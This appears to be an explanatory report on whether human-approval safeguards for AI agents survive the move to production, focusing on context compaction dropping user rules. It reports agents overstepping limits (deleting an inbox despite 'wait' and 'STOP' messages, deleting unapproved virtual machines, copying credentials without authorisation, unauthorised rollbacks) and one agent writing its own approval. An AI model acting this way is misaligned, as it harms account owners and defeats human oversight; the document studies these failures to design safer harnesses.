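# Whether human confirmation safeguards persist when AI agents move from testing to production

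## What a confirmation safeguard is and where it can be placed

Where the requirement to ask for permission is placed largely determines whether an AI agent that asked in testing will still ask on a live account. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on other systems, such as sorting a mailbox or paying an invoice. A confirmation safeguard requires a person to approve an agent's action before it takes effect. These safeguards matter most for destructive actions, which are hard or impossible to undo. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, lets agents read data without approval, calls for one reviewer on low-risk changes, and reserves stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders.

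The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text, so it cannot delete anything on its own. The software around it is called the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the execution system that determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call and when a run may stop. A tool is an operation that the harness offers to the model, such as "search the mailbox". A tool call is structured text in which the model names a tool and fills in the details. The call is only a request. For example, Anthropic notes that with a file-storage tool for its Claude models, Claude outputs a request for a file operation and the developer's own application runs it.

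A model's context window holds everything the model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* guide compares it to a working memory, separate from the training data. The context window includes the system message, standing text that the developer places before the conversation. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the harness builds its system message from several components, including one with behavioural rules on safety and policy. The harness uses a credential, usually a digital token with a list of permissions, to prove to an outside service that it may act for an account. A test environment uses dummy data or a spare account, so mistakes do little harm. In production, the same agent works on accounts that people depend on.

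### One deletion, from request to effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to go through an inbox, propose messages to delete, and wait for an answer before deleting any. The harness sends the model the system message, the user's instruction, the tool descriptions and the history so far. At some point the model returns a call to the delete tool that identifies one message. The mailbox is still unchanged. The harness reads the call and, if it runs the call, sends a request to the email service along with the credential. The service checks the credential's permissions and deletes the message. In Gmail this deletion is immediate and permanent, according to Google's method reference, which recommends moving messages to the trash instead. The harness adds the service's reply to the working text, and the loop repeats. In each round, the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* also checks whether the text has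 passed a threshold for context compaction, which replaces older text with a shorter version so that the work can continue.

A person's approval can enter this path at four places.

| Place | What should happen to the deletion | Who can change it | Can the model disregard it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule in the context window | The model asks before it issues the call | The developer, the user, and any software that edits the working text | Yes |
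| Enforced gate in the harness | The harness holds the call until a person answers | Whoever controls the harness settings, often the user | No, if every route to the action passes through the gate |
| Confirmation by the email service | The service holds the request until a person confirms | The service provider, in some cases an account administrator | No, unless the agent can answer the confirmation itself |
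| Credential that cannot delete | The service refuses the request | The developer who requests permissions and the account holder who grants them | No, unless the agent can reach a broader credential |

A written rule is only text that the model reads, so it works only if the model follows it. OpenAI relies on such rules for agents that operate a computer. According to the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI trains them to follow both its own policy for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that developers can adjust. OpenAI supplies the confirmation policy in the system message, which lets it rewrite the policy quickly when a problem turns up. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions, 0.99 on high-stakes communication and 0.93 on general confirmations. These scores are high but don't guarantee that the model will ask for confirmation, and they apply to a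 model that has been given the policy.

The same card describes a case from OpenAI's internal use in which a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. Sol could not find those names, picked three others without asking, and ran the cleanup on them. OpenAI describes the absolute rate of such behaviour as low and reports that its newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. A better model can be less likely to disregard a rule, but it cannot follow one that has dropped out of its context window, as happened in the February 2026 inbox incident.

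An enforced gate is software outside the model that blocks an action until a person approves it. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop*, the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes a typical sequence. The harness runs a tool if it is on an allowed list or, failing that, if a person has already marked it as trusted. Otherwise a person decides, and a refusal cancels the call. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) puts a list of forbidden actions first, so some calls are blocked without reaching a person.

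*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the most formal explanation of why a model cannot bypass such a gate through its outputs. In the paper's design, the model proposes an action, a fixed rule-checker decides whether to allow it, and a separate component executes it. Its theorem states that no sequence of model outputs can bring about a denied action, provided that the checker is deterministic, contains no language model, and examines every action. The last condition is easy to miss in practice. An agent with a gated delete tool may still be able to delete email from the same mailbox through an ungated tool that runs arbitrary commands. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software vulnerabilities, advises developers in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* to avoid such open-ended tools where possible.

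A gate's reliability also depends on what it is attached to. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) studied banking customer-service agents that had to verify a customer's identity before changing any record. One version opened the record-changing tools only in the right phase of the conversation, but the software had to infer the phase, and a wrong inference could bypass the check. With the same precondition attached directly to the tools, unauthorised changes fell to 0 of 467 and task success held up. The precondition was an identity check, not human approval, but an approval gate that depends on a guess about the agent's situation would have the same weakness.

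A gate is much easier for the people who run the harness to change or remove. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats the level of autonomy as a harness setting that can vary by task, tool and organisational policy. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes five permission levels in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ranging from prompting for everything dangerous to no gates. In Workato's automation product, builders turn on confirmation for each skill from a drop-down menu, according to the company's *User confirmation* page. An approval can also cover either one exact action or a whole class of actions.

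The email service could also require confirmation itself, and this would count as an enforced gate too. Gmail's delete method has no such step. The request identifies only the account and the message, and the deletion happens immediately. Other services can add a confirmation step. OWASP accepts human approval either in the agent's tool or in the system that receives the request, and Cloudflare, which sells infrastructure for agents, includes the connected server among the places that can request approval. The confirmation has to reach a person, because if the service only displays an "Are you sure?" box in a browser that the agent controls, the agent can click it. Workato distinguishes confirmation by the user from approval by someone else, such as a manager. Sending the question to a second person through a channel the agent cannot use would prevent the agent from answering it.

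A narrow credential removes the agent's ability to take an action, so a person decides when granting permissions instead of confirming each deletion. Google divides access to Gmail into scopes, which are named sets of permissions. With `gmail.readonly`, an agent can view messages and settings. With `gmail.modify`, it can read, write and send mail but cannot permanently delete a message outright. Only the full-mail scope allows that, and Google tells developers to request it only if their application needs to bypass the trash. Google's servers enforce these limits regardless of what the model writes. An agent with `gmail.modify` can still take many unwanted actions, including sending mail.

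A narrow credential also protects only while the agent cannot reach a broader one. In another case from its internal use, OpenAI found that Sol, asked to keep a data job running, had searched hidden credential stores on one machine and copied access tokens to another without authorisation.

### Persistence and the route to an unapproved effect

Persistence is the probability that a person is asked, given that the agent attempts an action that needs approval in production:

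persistence = P(a person is asked | the agent attempts an action that needs approval, in production)

An attempt begins when the action becomes the agent's next step, whether the agent then issues the tool call or stops to ask. If only tool calls counted, an agent that follows a written rule would never register an attempt, because it asks before calling the tool. "Asked" means that the action waits for the answer, so announcing a deletion while carrying it out does not count. The same probability measured in the test environment gives the figure for comparison.

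Persistence differs from how often an agent asks overall. Suppose an agent performs 100 steps in a mailbox, five of them deletions. If it asks before 40 of the reading steps and none of the deletions, it asks on 40% of its steps, but its persistence is zero. If it asks only before each of the five deletions, it asks on 5% of its steps, and its persistence is one. OpenAI separately evaluates needless asking, where an agent seeks permission although the task is clear and no policy calls for it. AWS warns that sending every action to a reviewer produces rubber-stamp approvals. Persistence does not capture that problem, since it measures whether a person was asked, not whether the person read the question.

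It is also awkward to measure, because a log of approval prompts omits attempts that never triggered one. Attempts have to be counted from another source, such as the harness's record of tool calls or the service's record of deletions.

For an action to take effect without approval, three things must hold together. The agent goes ahead without asking, because the written rule is missing or because the model disregards it. The action is executable with the credentials the agent holds. And no enforced gate stops it, whether in the harness or at the service. As a product of conditional probabilities:

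P(unapproved effect | attempt) = P(rule missing or disregarded | attempt) × P(executable | attempt, rule missing or disregarded) × P(no gate stops it | attempt, rule missing or disregarded, executable)

Some models ask for confirmation even without a rule requiring it, so the first factor counts a missing rule only when the agent then fails to ask. The product is exact under the ordinary rules of probability and does not assume that the three factors are independent. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so low persistence need not mean harm. For example, an agent might never ask before trying to delete data, but a read-only credential would still block the deletion.

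Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, varied the first two conditions separately in a simulated environment, with five models and 300 runs for each combination. They counted a violation only when an unauthorised action changed the environment and nothing interrupted it. They recorded no violations when no forbidden action was available, whether or not the rules were still in the agent's working text. When a forbidden action was available, violations occurred in 9.33% of runs with the rules intact and 55% with the rules removed. In the 9.33%, the model disregarded a rule it could read. These are rates per run, and in some runs the agent may never have attempted the forbidden action, so they support the structure of the product but do not provide values for it.

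Scope extension means giving an agent access to accounts, data or actions beyond those it was tested on, and it can raise all three factors at once. A real mailbox with years of messages fills the context window faster than a small test inbox, so compaction is more likely to happen and remove the written rule. A broader credential allows deletions that the service would have blocked before. New tools may also bypass the gate if it covers only listed tools and nobody adds them to the list. A gate that requires confirmation for everything outside an allowed list would catch them.

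Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can produce a large increase in the result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the three factors are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 in testing, which gives an unapproved effect in 1 of 100 attempts. If scope extension doubles each factor, the rate rises to 8 in 100. A team that checks each factor separately, with the other two at their test values, would see three doublings and could easily miss the eightfold rise.

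## How the instruction to ask first drops out of the agent's context

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to check her real inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". By her account, this arrangement had worked well on what she called her toy inbox, but this time the agent began deleting messages without asking. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was running on.

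Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account on his weblog with a description of her screenshot, which shows her chat with the agent. The agent is running terminal commands, including one that carries the comment "Nuclear option" and targets everything in the inbox older than 15 February that is not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asks what the agent is doing. She writes "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent keeps issuing commands, including one meant to loop until nothing old remains.

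The screenshot supports the claims that the agent was clearing the inbox in bulk and that Yue's messages did not halt it. The extent of the damage is less clear. Yue did not say in these posts how many emails the agent deleted, and the comment on the "Nuclear option" command refers to trashing, not permanent deletion.

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Confirming this would require the summary that the harness stored or the model's full input after compaction, because a chat window does not show the text that the harness sends to the model. Willison repeated her explanation without examining either record. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around the case in *Lost in Context Compaction*, but they also treat it as a reported incident.

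Her explanation that the agent lost an earlier instruction also doesn't account for why the stop messages she sent during the deletions had no effect. The harness may have held the messages while the agent worked through its commands, or the model may have received them and kept deleting.

### How compaction works

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure and studies it in OpenCode, an open-source harness for programming agents. The harness counts tokens, the word fragments a model processes. After each of the model's turns, it compares the count with a threshold, which most harnesses set at 90 to 95% of the context window. Once the count reaches the threshold, the harness has the model summarise the work so far, then starts a fresh context with the system message, the summary and an instruction to continue. When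 the new context fills up, the procedure repeats, with the model summarising the previous summary and whatever has happened since.

Whether a written rule stays in context therefore depends on where it was written. OpenCode resends the system message each time, so a rule the developer put there is kept word for word. A rule the user typed into the conversation, as Yue did, is kept only if the summary restates it. Some harnesses also keep the most recent turns unchanged, but those won't include an instruction from the start of a long task. Once a summary omits the rule, later summaries cannot restore it unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it recorded elsewhere.

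In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, summarization shrank histories of about 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average, to a few hundred tokens. The length of a summary hardly depended on the length of the history. One model wrote 672 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 for one ten times as long. A longer history therefore leaves less room in the summary for any one rule. On logs of agents using tools, retention reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories grew.

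### Why the goal survives and the limit does not

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task. The agent needs a limit to do the task correctly, but it can continue without one. Suppose a summary of an inbox session reads, "The user wants old newsletters cleared out. The first 240 messages are done. Resume at message 241." An agent can work from that for hours. Somebody would notice if the summary left out the goal, because the agent would have nothing to do, but leaving out "wait for my approval" produces no error and may even speed up the work.

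The summary can also change the task. Wang and colleagues show a session in which the user had asked the agent to suggest what to delete. After compaction, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam messages, and the agent deleted ten.

An agent can also often recover its goal and progress from outside the context window. A programming agent can reread its files, and an email agent can list the mailbox again. But a rule mentioned in passing, such as "ask me first," usually exists only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues argue that current benchmarks hide this problem because they set a fixed goal and leave the agent's work on disk. In their tests, rules disappeared from the summaries of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but both models scored about as well with frequent compaction as with rare compaction, so a team that tracks only task success would not notice the loss.

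Whether a rule survives also depends on its position, and a rule that the user states only once, at the beginning of a large job, is the most likely to be lost. With one of the better compactors in their tests, Wang and colleagues found that 36% of rules survived at the start of a 100,000-token history, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. When they halved the history, survival at the start rose to 59%, while survival at the end barely changed. They attribute the pattern to the distance between the rule and the request to summarise, which comes last.

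Telling the summarising model to keep such rules helps, but most rules still disappeared in tests. OpenCode's summary prompt already tells the model to include constraints that should persist, and OpenClaw's compaction prompt, known as Pi, has a section for constraints and preferences, yet rules go missing under both. Wang and colleagues extended a more general prompt with an explicit order to preserve every lasting constraint. On long chat histories, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another. When users marked a rule as important, its survival on logs of tool use rose from 9.1% to 22.0% with one compactor.

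Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, conclude instead that the loss comes from rewriting the text rather than shortening it. They point to a comparison by Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025) in which replacing old tool outputs with placeholders solved as many coding tasks as summarising did. This is weak evidence about rules because, as Salle and colleagues note, both methods left the original task prompt in place, so neither could have lost a rule stated there. The simplest compactor that Wang and colleagues tried keeps only the last five turns and rewrites nothing, yet it lost virtually every rule stated at the start. Exempting a rule from removal is what protects it, which is the idea behind constraint pinning.

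### A small test inbox never triggers compaction

This example uses invented numbers to show how inbox size alone can make live use differ from a test. Each message takes up 500 tokens, and the harness compacts whenever 160,000 tokens have accumulated. The example leaves out the space taken by the summaries and the agent's own output.

- Test inbox: 100 messages × 500 tokens = 50,000 tokens, so compaction never happens.
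- Live inbox: 6,000 messages × 500 tokens = 3,000,000 tokens, and 3,000,000 ÷ 160,000 = 18.75, so compaction happens 18 times.

If the rule has a probability of 0.9 of surviving each compaction, the probability that it survives all of them is

0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15

In the test inbox, the same probability is 1. The rule is equally good in both cases, and the model is equally obedient. Running the test a thousand times would not reveal the difference, because no run would reach the threshold. The test measures whether the agent follows a rule it can read, which is only part of the persistence defined earlier.

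The calculation assumes that a rule has the same chance of surviving each compaction, however it came through the previous ones. This is probably not exactly true. A rule that is already in a summary's list of constraints may be more likely to survive the next compaction, which would raise the result above 0.15. If each summary restates the rule a little more vaguely, the result would be lower.

The other assumptions are within the range researchers have observed. Messages in the test mailbox that Wang and colleagues built average about 340 tokens. With a threshold of 160,000 tokens, Salle and colleagues counted an average of 15 compactions per run for GPT-5.4, 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex, about five for Claude Opus 4.6 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those runs were long programming and research tasks, so the counts do not carry over directly to email, but they show that replacing the model can change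 the number of compactions severalfold at the same threshold.

### How many rules survive

Estimates of the share of rules that survive compaction range from almost none to most. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 user constraints, including one that requires the agent to show each action and wait for approval. They placed each constraint at the start of 150 long histories, 50 each of ordinary chat, tool use and web research. After one compaction of the history into a summary, another model judged whether the summary still contained the constraint. In a check of 50 summaries, a human annotator agreed with that model on all of them.

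On average, 17% of the constraints survived, but the rate ranged from 0% to 98% across combinations of compactor and history, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular agent. Six of the compactors were small or openly available models or simple trimming methods, and together they kept about 6%. GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tested on longer histories and fewer cases, kept about 50% across two prompts. With the Pi prompt, it kept 98% on web research but only 6.7% on chat.

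Salle and colleagues studied 44 real sessions between people and coding agents, each with at least one compaction. They used a model to extract the constraints that users had stated before compaction. Of 269 constraints, 81% survived into the next summary. When a model from a different family judged survival, the figure was about 75%.

The summaries dropped only 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, which describe how the agent should work, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as a file the agent must not touch. The study's definition of a process instruction includes pausing for review between phases, so this category is the closest to a confirmation rule. The category contained only 39 constraints, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

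The same researchers also tracked whether rules survived repeated compactions in ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. The task prompt contains three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Models differed widely, with summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 missing 0.51 rules on average and those by GPT-5.3-Codex missing 2.73. Opus also compacted less often, so the later averages come largely from the GPT models, and that shift may account for part of the increase in missing rules.

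In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) measured how many safety rules survived a fixed number of compaction rounds. They collected 20 sets of configuration files, in which developers write standing instructions for agents, and compacted them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 using Claude Code's compaction command. Each round halved the text, and the prompt included an instruction to keep every safety rule verbatim. Of the safety rules, 53% remained after one round and 10% after five.

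This result also roughly tests the independence assumption. If rules had survived each round independently with probability 0.53, about 4% would have remained after five rounds. The observed 10% suggests that some rules are more likely to survive than others, and that rules which survive the first round have a higher survival rate in later ones.

| Study | Rules tested | Compactions | Share kept |
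|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 15 invented user constraints at the start of long histories | 1 | 17% on average, from 0% to 98% |
| Salle and colleagues, real sessions | 269 constraints from users of coding agents | 1 | 81% overall, about 64% of process instructions |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | Three rules against cheating | Up to about 30 | About 69% in the first summary, 36% in the tenth |
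| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules in 20 sets of configuration files | 5 | 53% after one round, 10% after five |

Several differences in design explain the gap between 17% and 81%. The invented constraints had little to do with the surrounding conversation. For example, a rule about metric units might appear at the start of a history about something else. Real users mostly stated requirements relevant to their work, and more than a third of those requirements described the product itself. Excluding that third lowers the real-session figure from 81% to about 74%, so the mix of constraints accounts for only part of the gap. The first study also used many weaker models to compact the histories, and it placed each constraint as far as possible from the request to summarise.

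To check whether constraints were lost because they were invented, Wang and colleagues examined 126 that people had written in software issue reports. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these. This was better than most results with the invented constraints, partly because the agents sometimes repeated a constraint while working, so it appeared again in the history being summarized. It was still far below 81%, which suggests that the compactors and the length of the histories mattered more than whether the constraints were invented.

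The 53% survival rate that Zerhoudi and colleagues report seems low, given that halving a text is much gentler than shrinking it 182-fold. This may be because configuration files can be dense with rules, and because the researchers cut off any output that exceeded its token budget before scoring it, which removed whatever came last. A harness that reloads such files from disk after each compaction would avoid this loss.

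In real sessions, 64% of process instructions survived a single compaction, which is probably the most relevant figure for a confirmation rule. The inbox example uses a higher rate, 0.9.

Avoiding compaction would not fully solve the problem, because a rule can remain in the context window and still have little influence if it lies 100,000 tokens back. Wang and colleagues gave a model the complete history, with the constraint still at the start, and asked it to choose between a compliant and a non-compliant response. It chose the compliant one in 59 to 71% of cases, compared with 46 to 51% when the history contained no constraint. When they placed the constraint after the compacted text, just before the question, compliance rose above 93%.

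### Reconstructing the mailbox case

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the sequence Yue described could occur. They gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a mailbox of 460 messages, most of them from the public archive of emails from the energy company Enron. The mailbox held about 157,000 tokens, deliberately exceeding the 100,000-token compaction threshold. In the user's message, they instructed the agent to go through the whole inbox, suggest deletions and not act until told to. The agent had a delete tool, and no enforced check prevented it from using the tool without approval. Whenever the agent paused, a script sent a message to keep going, but never one approving a deletion.

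The researchers ran the agent up to its first compaction 20 times, using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. They then continued each run five times with differently worded versions of "keep going", giving 100 continuations. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted messages in 30 of the 100 continuations afterwards. When the first message after compaction restated the instruction to ask first, the number fell to 13 of 100.

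Five of the 20 summaries kept the rule to ask first, and 25 of the 100 continuations started from those five. A deletion occurred in 28 of the 75 continuations without the rule (37%) and in two of the 25 with it (8%). The difference is consistent with the missing rule causing the deletions, but continuations from the same summary are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than 100 independent continuations would provide.

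The experiment also compares the first part of a session with a later part, and an agent may be more inclined to delete once it has reviewed most of the mailbox, even without compaction. Letting the same agent finish with its full history would have separated the two effects. The 13 deletions after a restated rule suggest that the missing sentence was not the only cause. In one of those sessions, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, deleting eight messages.

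The reconstruction makes Yue's explanation plausible because it reproduces the failure with the same kind of instruction and the same compaction prompt, but it cannot establish what happened in her session. Losing a rule also does not usually lead to a violation. Salle and colleagues examined what agents did between successive compactions in ProgramBench. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where the summary had dropped it and in 3 of 1,040 cases where the summary had kept it. The rate was about twice as high without the rule, but there were so few violations that chance could explain the difference. An agent cleaning an inbox is more likely to break a dropped rule than these figures suggest, because the forbidden action is the natural next step of its task. More tightly controlled experiments that remove and restore rules measure the effect better.

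### Long-term memory and the loss of authority

Compaction affects one session. Many agents also keep a long-term memory, a store of short notes that they write from past conversations and read in later ones. Shah and Kathrotia treat compaction and memory writing as versions of the same process, in which software rewrites text and loses part of it. An agent can also write its memories from a summary, and then whatever the summary omitted is missing from its long-term memory too.

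An agent's memory can keep a claim but lose the limits on how the agent may use it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this authority collapse in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. Their example is a note that the user lives in Seattle. The agent may update the user's profile if the user said so, but should check first if the information came from a third party's report. Once the note reads only "The user lives in Seattle", the agent can't tell which case applies. The claim may well be true, but the note no longer records whether anyone authorised the agent to act on it.

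In one of the seven kinds of collapse in the study, the memory records the agent's own suggestion as the user's decision. Suppose an agent proposes deleting all newsletters, and the user never answers. If the stored note reads "the user decided to delete all newsletters", an agent in a later session would find what looks like the user's approval.

To measure how often this happens, Zhan and colleagues used 50 customer-service conversations to create 350 matched pairs. Each pair contained the same claim, once from the user and once from a source that could not authorise the later action. They tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, though only in 17.8% of cases on average. The rate is low partly because the systems recorded only 26% of the unauthorised claims. About two-thirds of the recorded claims gained authority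 that their source had lacked. The one combination without collapse had stored none of the claims.

The researchers then gave agents such stripped-down memories and a task that depended on them. On average, the agents took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases. In a test that ran from the original conversation to the final action, the rate was 16.9%. It fell to zero when the system labelled each stored memory with what it could authorise. Success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

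The zero comes from favourable conditions, because the researchers chose the acting model for this test after it had followed correct labels best in an earlier trial. Like a written rule, the labels work only if the model follows them.

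## What agents do once the instruction is gone, and how far restoring it helps

An agent that has lost the instruction to ask before acting may still ask. To measure how often agents go ahead without asking, researchers have to remove the instruction deliberately. Ying and colleagues did this in 1,800 runs covering 16 kinds of office and technical work.

### Removing the rule and the forbidden action separately

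Every task in their simulation was legitimate, and the agent could always end it within the rules, if necessary by reporting that it was stuck. The researchers switched three things on and off independently:

- Time pressure, which they added through the system message, for example as an approaching release deadline.
- Missing rules. After a fixed number of turns, the harness replaced the agent's history with a progress summary that left out what the agent must not do.
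- An executable forbidden action. The environment offered a tool for it only after the agent had finished the earlier, permitted steps.

Six kinds of work, eight combinations, five models and five repetitions make 1,200 runs. Pooling the runs with and without time pressure gives the violation rates mentioned earlier, with 300 runs behind each:

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
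|---|---|---|
| Rules still in context | 0% | 9.33% |
| Rules removed | 0% | 55% |

Time pressure mattered much less. When the rules were missing and the action was available, it raised the rate at which models broke the rules from 49.3% to 60.7%, though one of the five models broke them slightly less often under pressure.

One of the six tasks was sorting a mailbox. The rule, close to the one Yue gave, was to present a list and then wait for confirmation before altering, archiving or deleting any message. The published totals imply that agents deleted messages in 31 of the 50 runs where the rule was missing and the delete tool was available. In the 50 runs where the rule was still in context, they deleted nothing.

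The researchers then combined time pressure, missing rules and an available forbidden action in ten new kinds of work, including customer refunds, credential changes and account suspensions. Agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 30% to 92% by model, and by task from 20% for granting access rights to 100% for rolling back a software release. When the researchers repeated all 250 runs with the rules left in place, they recorded no violations. This doesn't rule out rare failures, because a true rate of about 1.5% could produce no violations in 250 independent runs, and repetitions of the same ten tasks are not fully independent.

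### One rollback, with and without the rule

The rollback task shows how the failure unfolds. An operator asks the agent to inspect a failed software deployment and plan a return to an earlier version. The agent must not carry out the rollback or change live traffic. If a trial run fails, it must report the problem and wait for the release owner.

The agent inspects the deployment and starts the trial run, which fails because the system that controls it is unavailable. The environment then provides a tool that rolls back production directly, and the harness replaces the history with a summary. In the version without the operator's restrictions, the summary gives the objective as recovering the production service and adds that the trial failed and a direct rollback target is available. The agent calls the rollback tool and reports that a direct rollback is warranted. In the other version,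 the summary gives the same objective, followed by the operator's original restrictions. The same model contacts the release owner, describes the failed trial and the rising errors, and asks whether to authorise the rollback.

Ying and colleagues made this comparison in four of the ten new domains, with 100 runs for each kind of context. Agents never broke the rules when they had the full history or a summary that included the rules. When the summary omitted the rules, the violation rate was 87%.

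The 87% is high partly because these four domains had the highest violation rates of the ten. It also reflects the summary's broader objective, in addition to the missing prohibition. The operator had asked for a plan, but the summary described the job as recovering the service and pointed to a way of doing it. An agent told to prepare a plan might have stopped there more often, even without the prohibition. The summary's wording is still plausible, because real compaction can change a task in the same way, as it did in the mailbox reconstruction.

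The experimenters deliberately removed the rules in all of these runs, so the study measures what happens when a rule disappears but doesn't measure how often compaction removes one.

Its results also suggest that a test account can hide a missing rule. When no forbidden action was available, agents with and without rules both had a violation rate of zero. A team that tests a mail agent with a read-only credential would therefore see a clean record whether or not the agent had the rule. If the team then connects the agent to a live account where it can delete mail, the missing rule starts to matter, and the tests would not have revealed the problem. This is an inference, because Ying and colleagues switched a tool on and off inside a simulation and did not move an agent from a test account to a live one.

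### Violations after ordinary compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) let the compaction step itself drop the rule. Each session opened with a company policy, continued with routine work, and ended with a request that the policy forbade, such as emailing a contract to a lawyer outside the company. A program then checked whether the agent's tool call had the forbidden effect. The main experiment covered nine policies and seven models in 1,323 sessions.

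No model broke a policy while the full history was in context. After one compaction, the violation rate rose to 30%. Agents that had never received the policy took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions, so a single compaction removed almost two-thirds of the policy's effect. Four of the nine policies forbid things that models often refuse to do anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, which is why the 47% isn't higher.

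Violation rates after compaction ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek broke the policies in 16 of 27 sessions after compaction, compared with 10 of 27 when it had never seen them. Chen takes this as a sign that a compacted policy can be worse than none, because the summary presents the pending task as routine, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

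To check that the missing policy was responsible for the violations, Chen had three other models judge whether it was still present in 81 of the compacted contexts. By majority vote, it was present in 18, and none of those sessions ended in a violation. The violation rate in the other 63 was 40%. In a smaller but more direct test with GLM-5.1, a summary written without the policy led to violations in 60% of sessions, and the same summary with the policy restored led to none.

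The 30% figure depends on how much the harness compresses the text. Chen used a tight limit on summary length. In a separate test, loosening the limit from 15 words to 300 raised the policy's survival rate from 23% to 88% and cut the violation rate from 28% to 7%. Repeated compaction raised the violation rate, which reached 78% after four rounds.

Losing a rule can also have no visible effect. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested five models in 90 runs, including some with the policy missing from the context or damaged, and recorded no unsafe proposals. The final request probably explains much of the difference. Chen's sessions end with a request for the forbidden action, and the tasks in Ying and colleagues' study lead up to it, whereas Santos-Grueiro used a neutral request that did not call for it. An agent told to clear out an inbox is closer to the situations Chen and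 Ying and colleagues tested, because the user ultimately wants messages deleted.

### Which rules are lost, and which model writes the summary

Chen gave the same policies to three models through four channels and then compacted the conversation history. The violation rate did not increase when the policy was in the system message, which the harness kept intact. It rose by 50 percentage points when a user had stated the policy in the conversation, by 45 when the policy came from a memory entry, and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. Company rules that an agent looks up in a document would therefore not have the protection of the system message, even though they may be just as official.

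The type of rule mattered as much as the channel. Violations of local policies, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, rose by 50 points, while violations of general safety norms rose by 6. Models learn general norms in training and can still refuse to violate them when the written rule is missing, but training doesn't teach them a particular company's $100 purchase limit.

A rule to ask before deleting old newsletters has more in common with the local policies, because deleting newsletters is an ordinary, helpful action and only this user's instruction gives the agent a reason to ask first. Chen did not test a rule of this kind, but the nearest of the nine policies is probably the $100 limit, for which violations rose by 43 points after compaction. Violations of a ban on deleting production databases, where the model's own caution helps, rose by 14 points. Compaction had no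 effect on violations of the ban on switching off audit logs, so a team that tests only with flagrant requests would underestimate the problem.

The model that acts and the model that writes the summary need not be the same, and Chen also tested them in different pairings. Each cell in this table gives the violation rate over 15 sessions with local policies:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
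|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record in the main experiment came largely from its own summaries. When it acted on a summary by DeepSeek, it broke the policy in about half the sessions. Chen concludes that the summarising model, not the acting model, causes the failure. The results don't fully support this, because the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. Both models matter, so a team that replaces the summarising model to save money could weaken a safeguard without changing the agent it tested.

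The same can happen when a team changes its software framework. GLM's violation rate was 70% over 20 sessions with a ready-made summarising component from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents.

### Constraint pinning

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning, which keeps a rule out of compaction and reinserts it word for word afterwards. It needs no retraining and works in four steps:

1. The harness finds the rules in the conversation and copies them into a separate store.
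2. When the context window fills up, the harness compacts the history but leaves the store alone.
3. It inserts the stored rules, unchanged, into the new context alongside the summary.
4. It checks that the new context still contains the substance of every stored rule.

In Yue's case, "don't action until I tell you to" would have gone into the store with her first message, and the model would have received the same words after every compaction.

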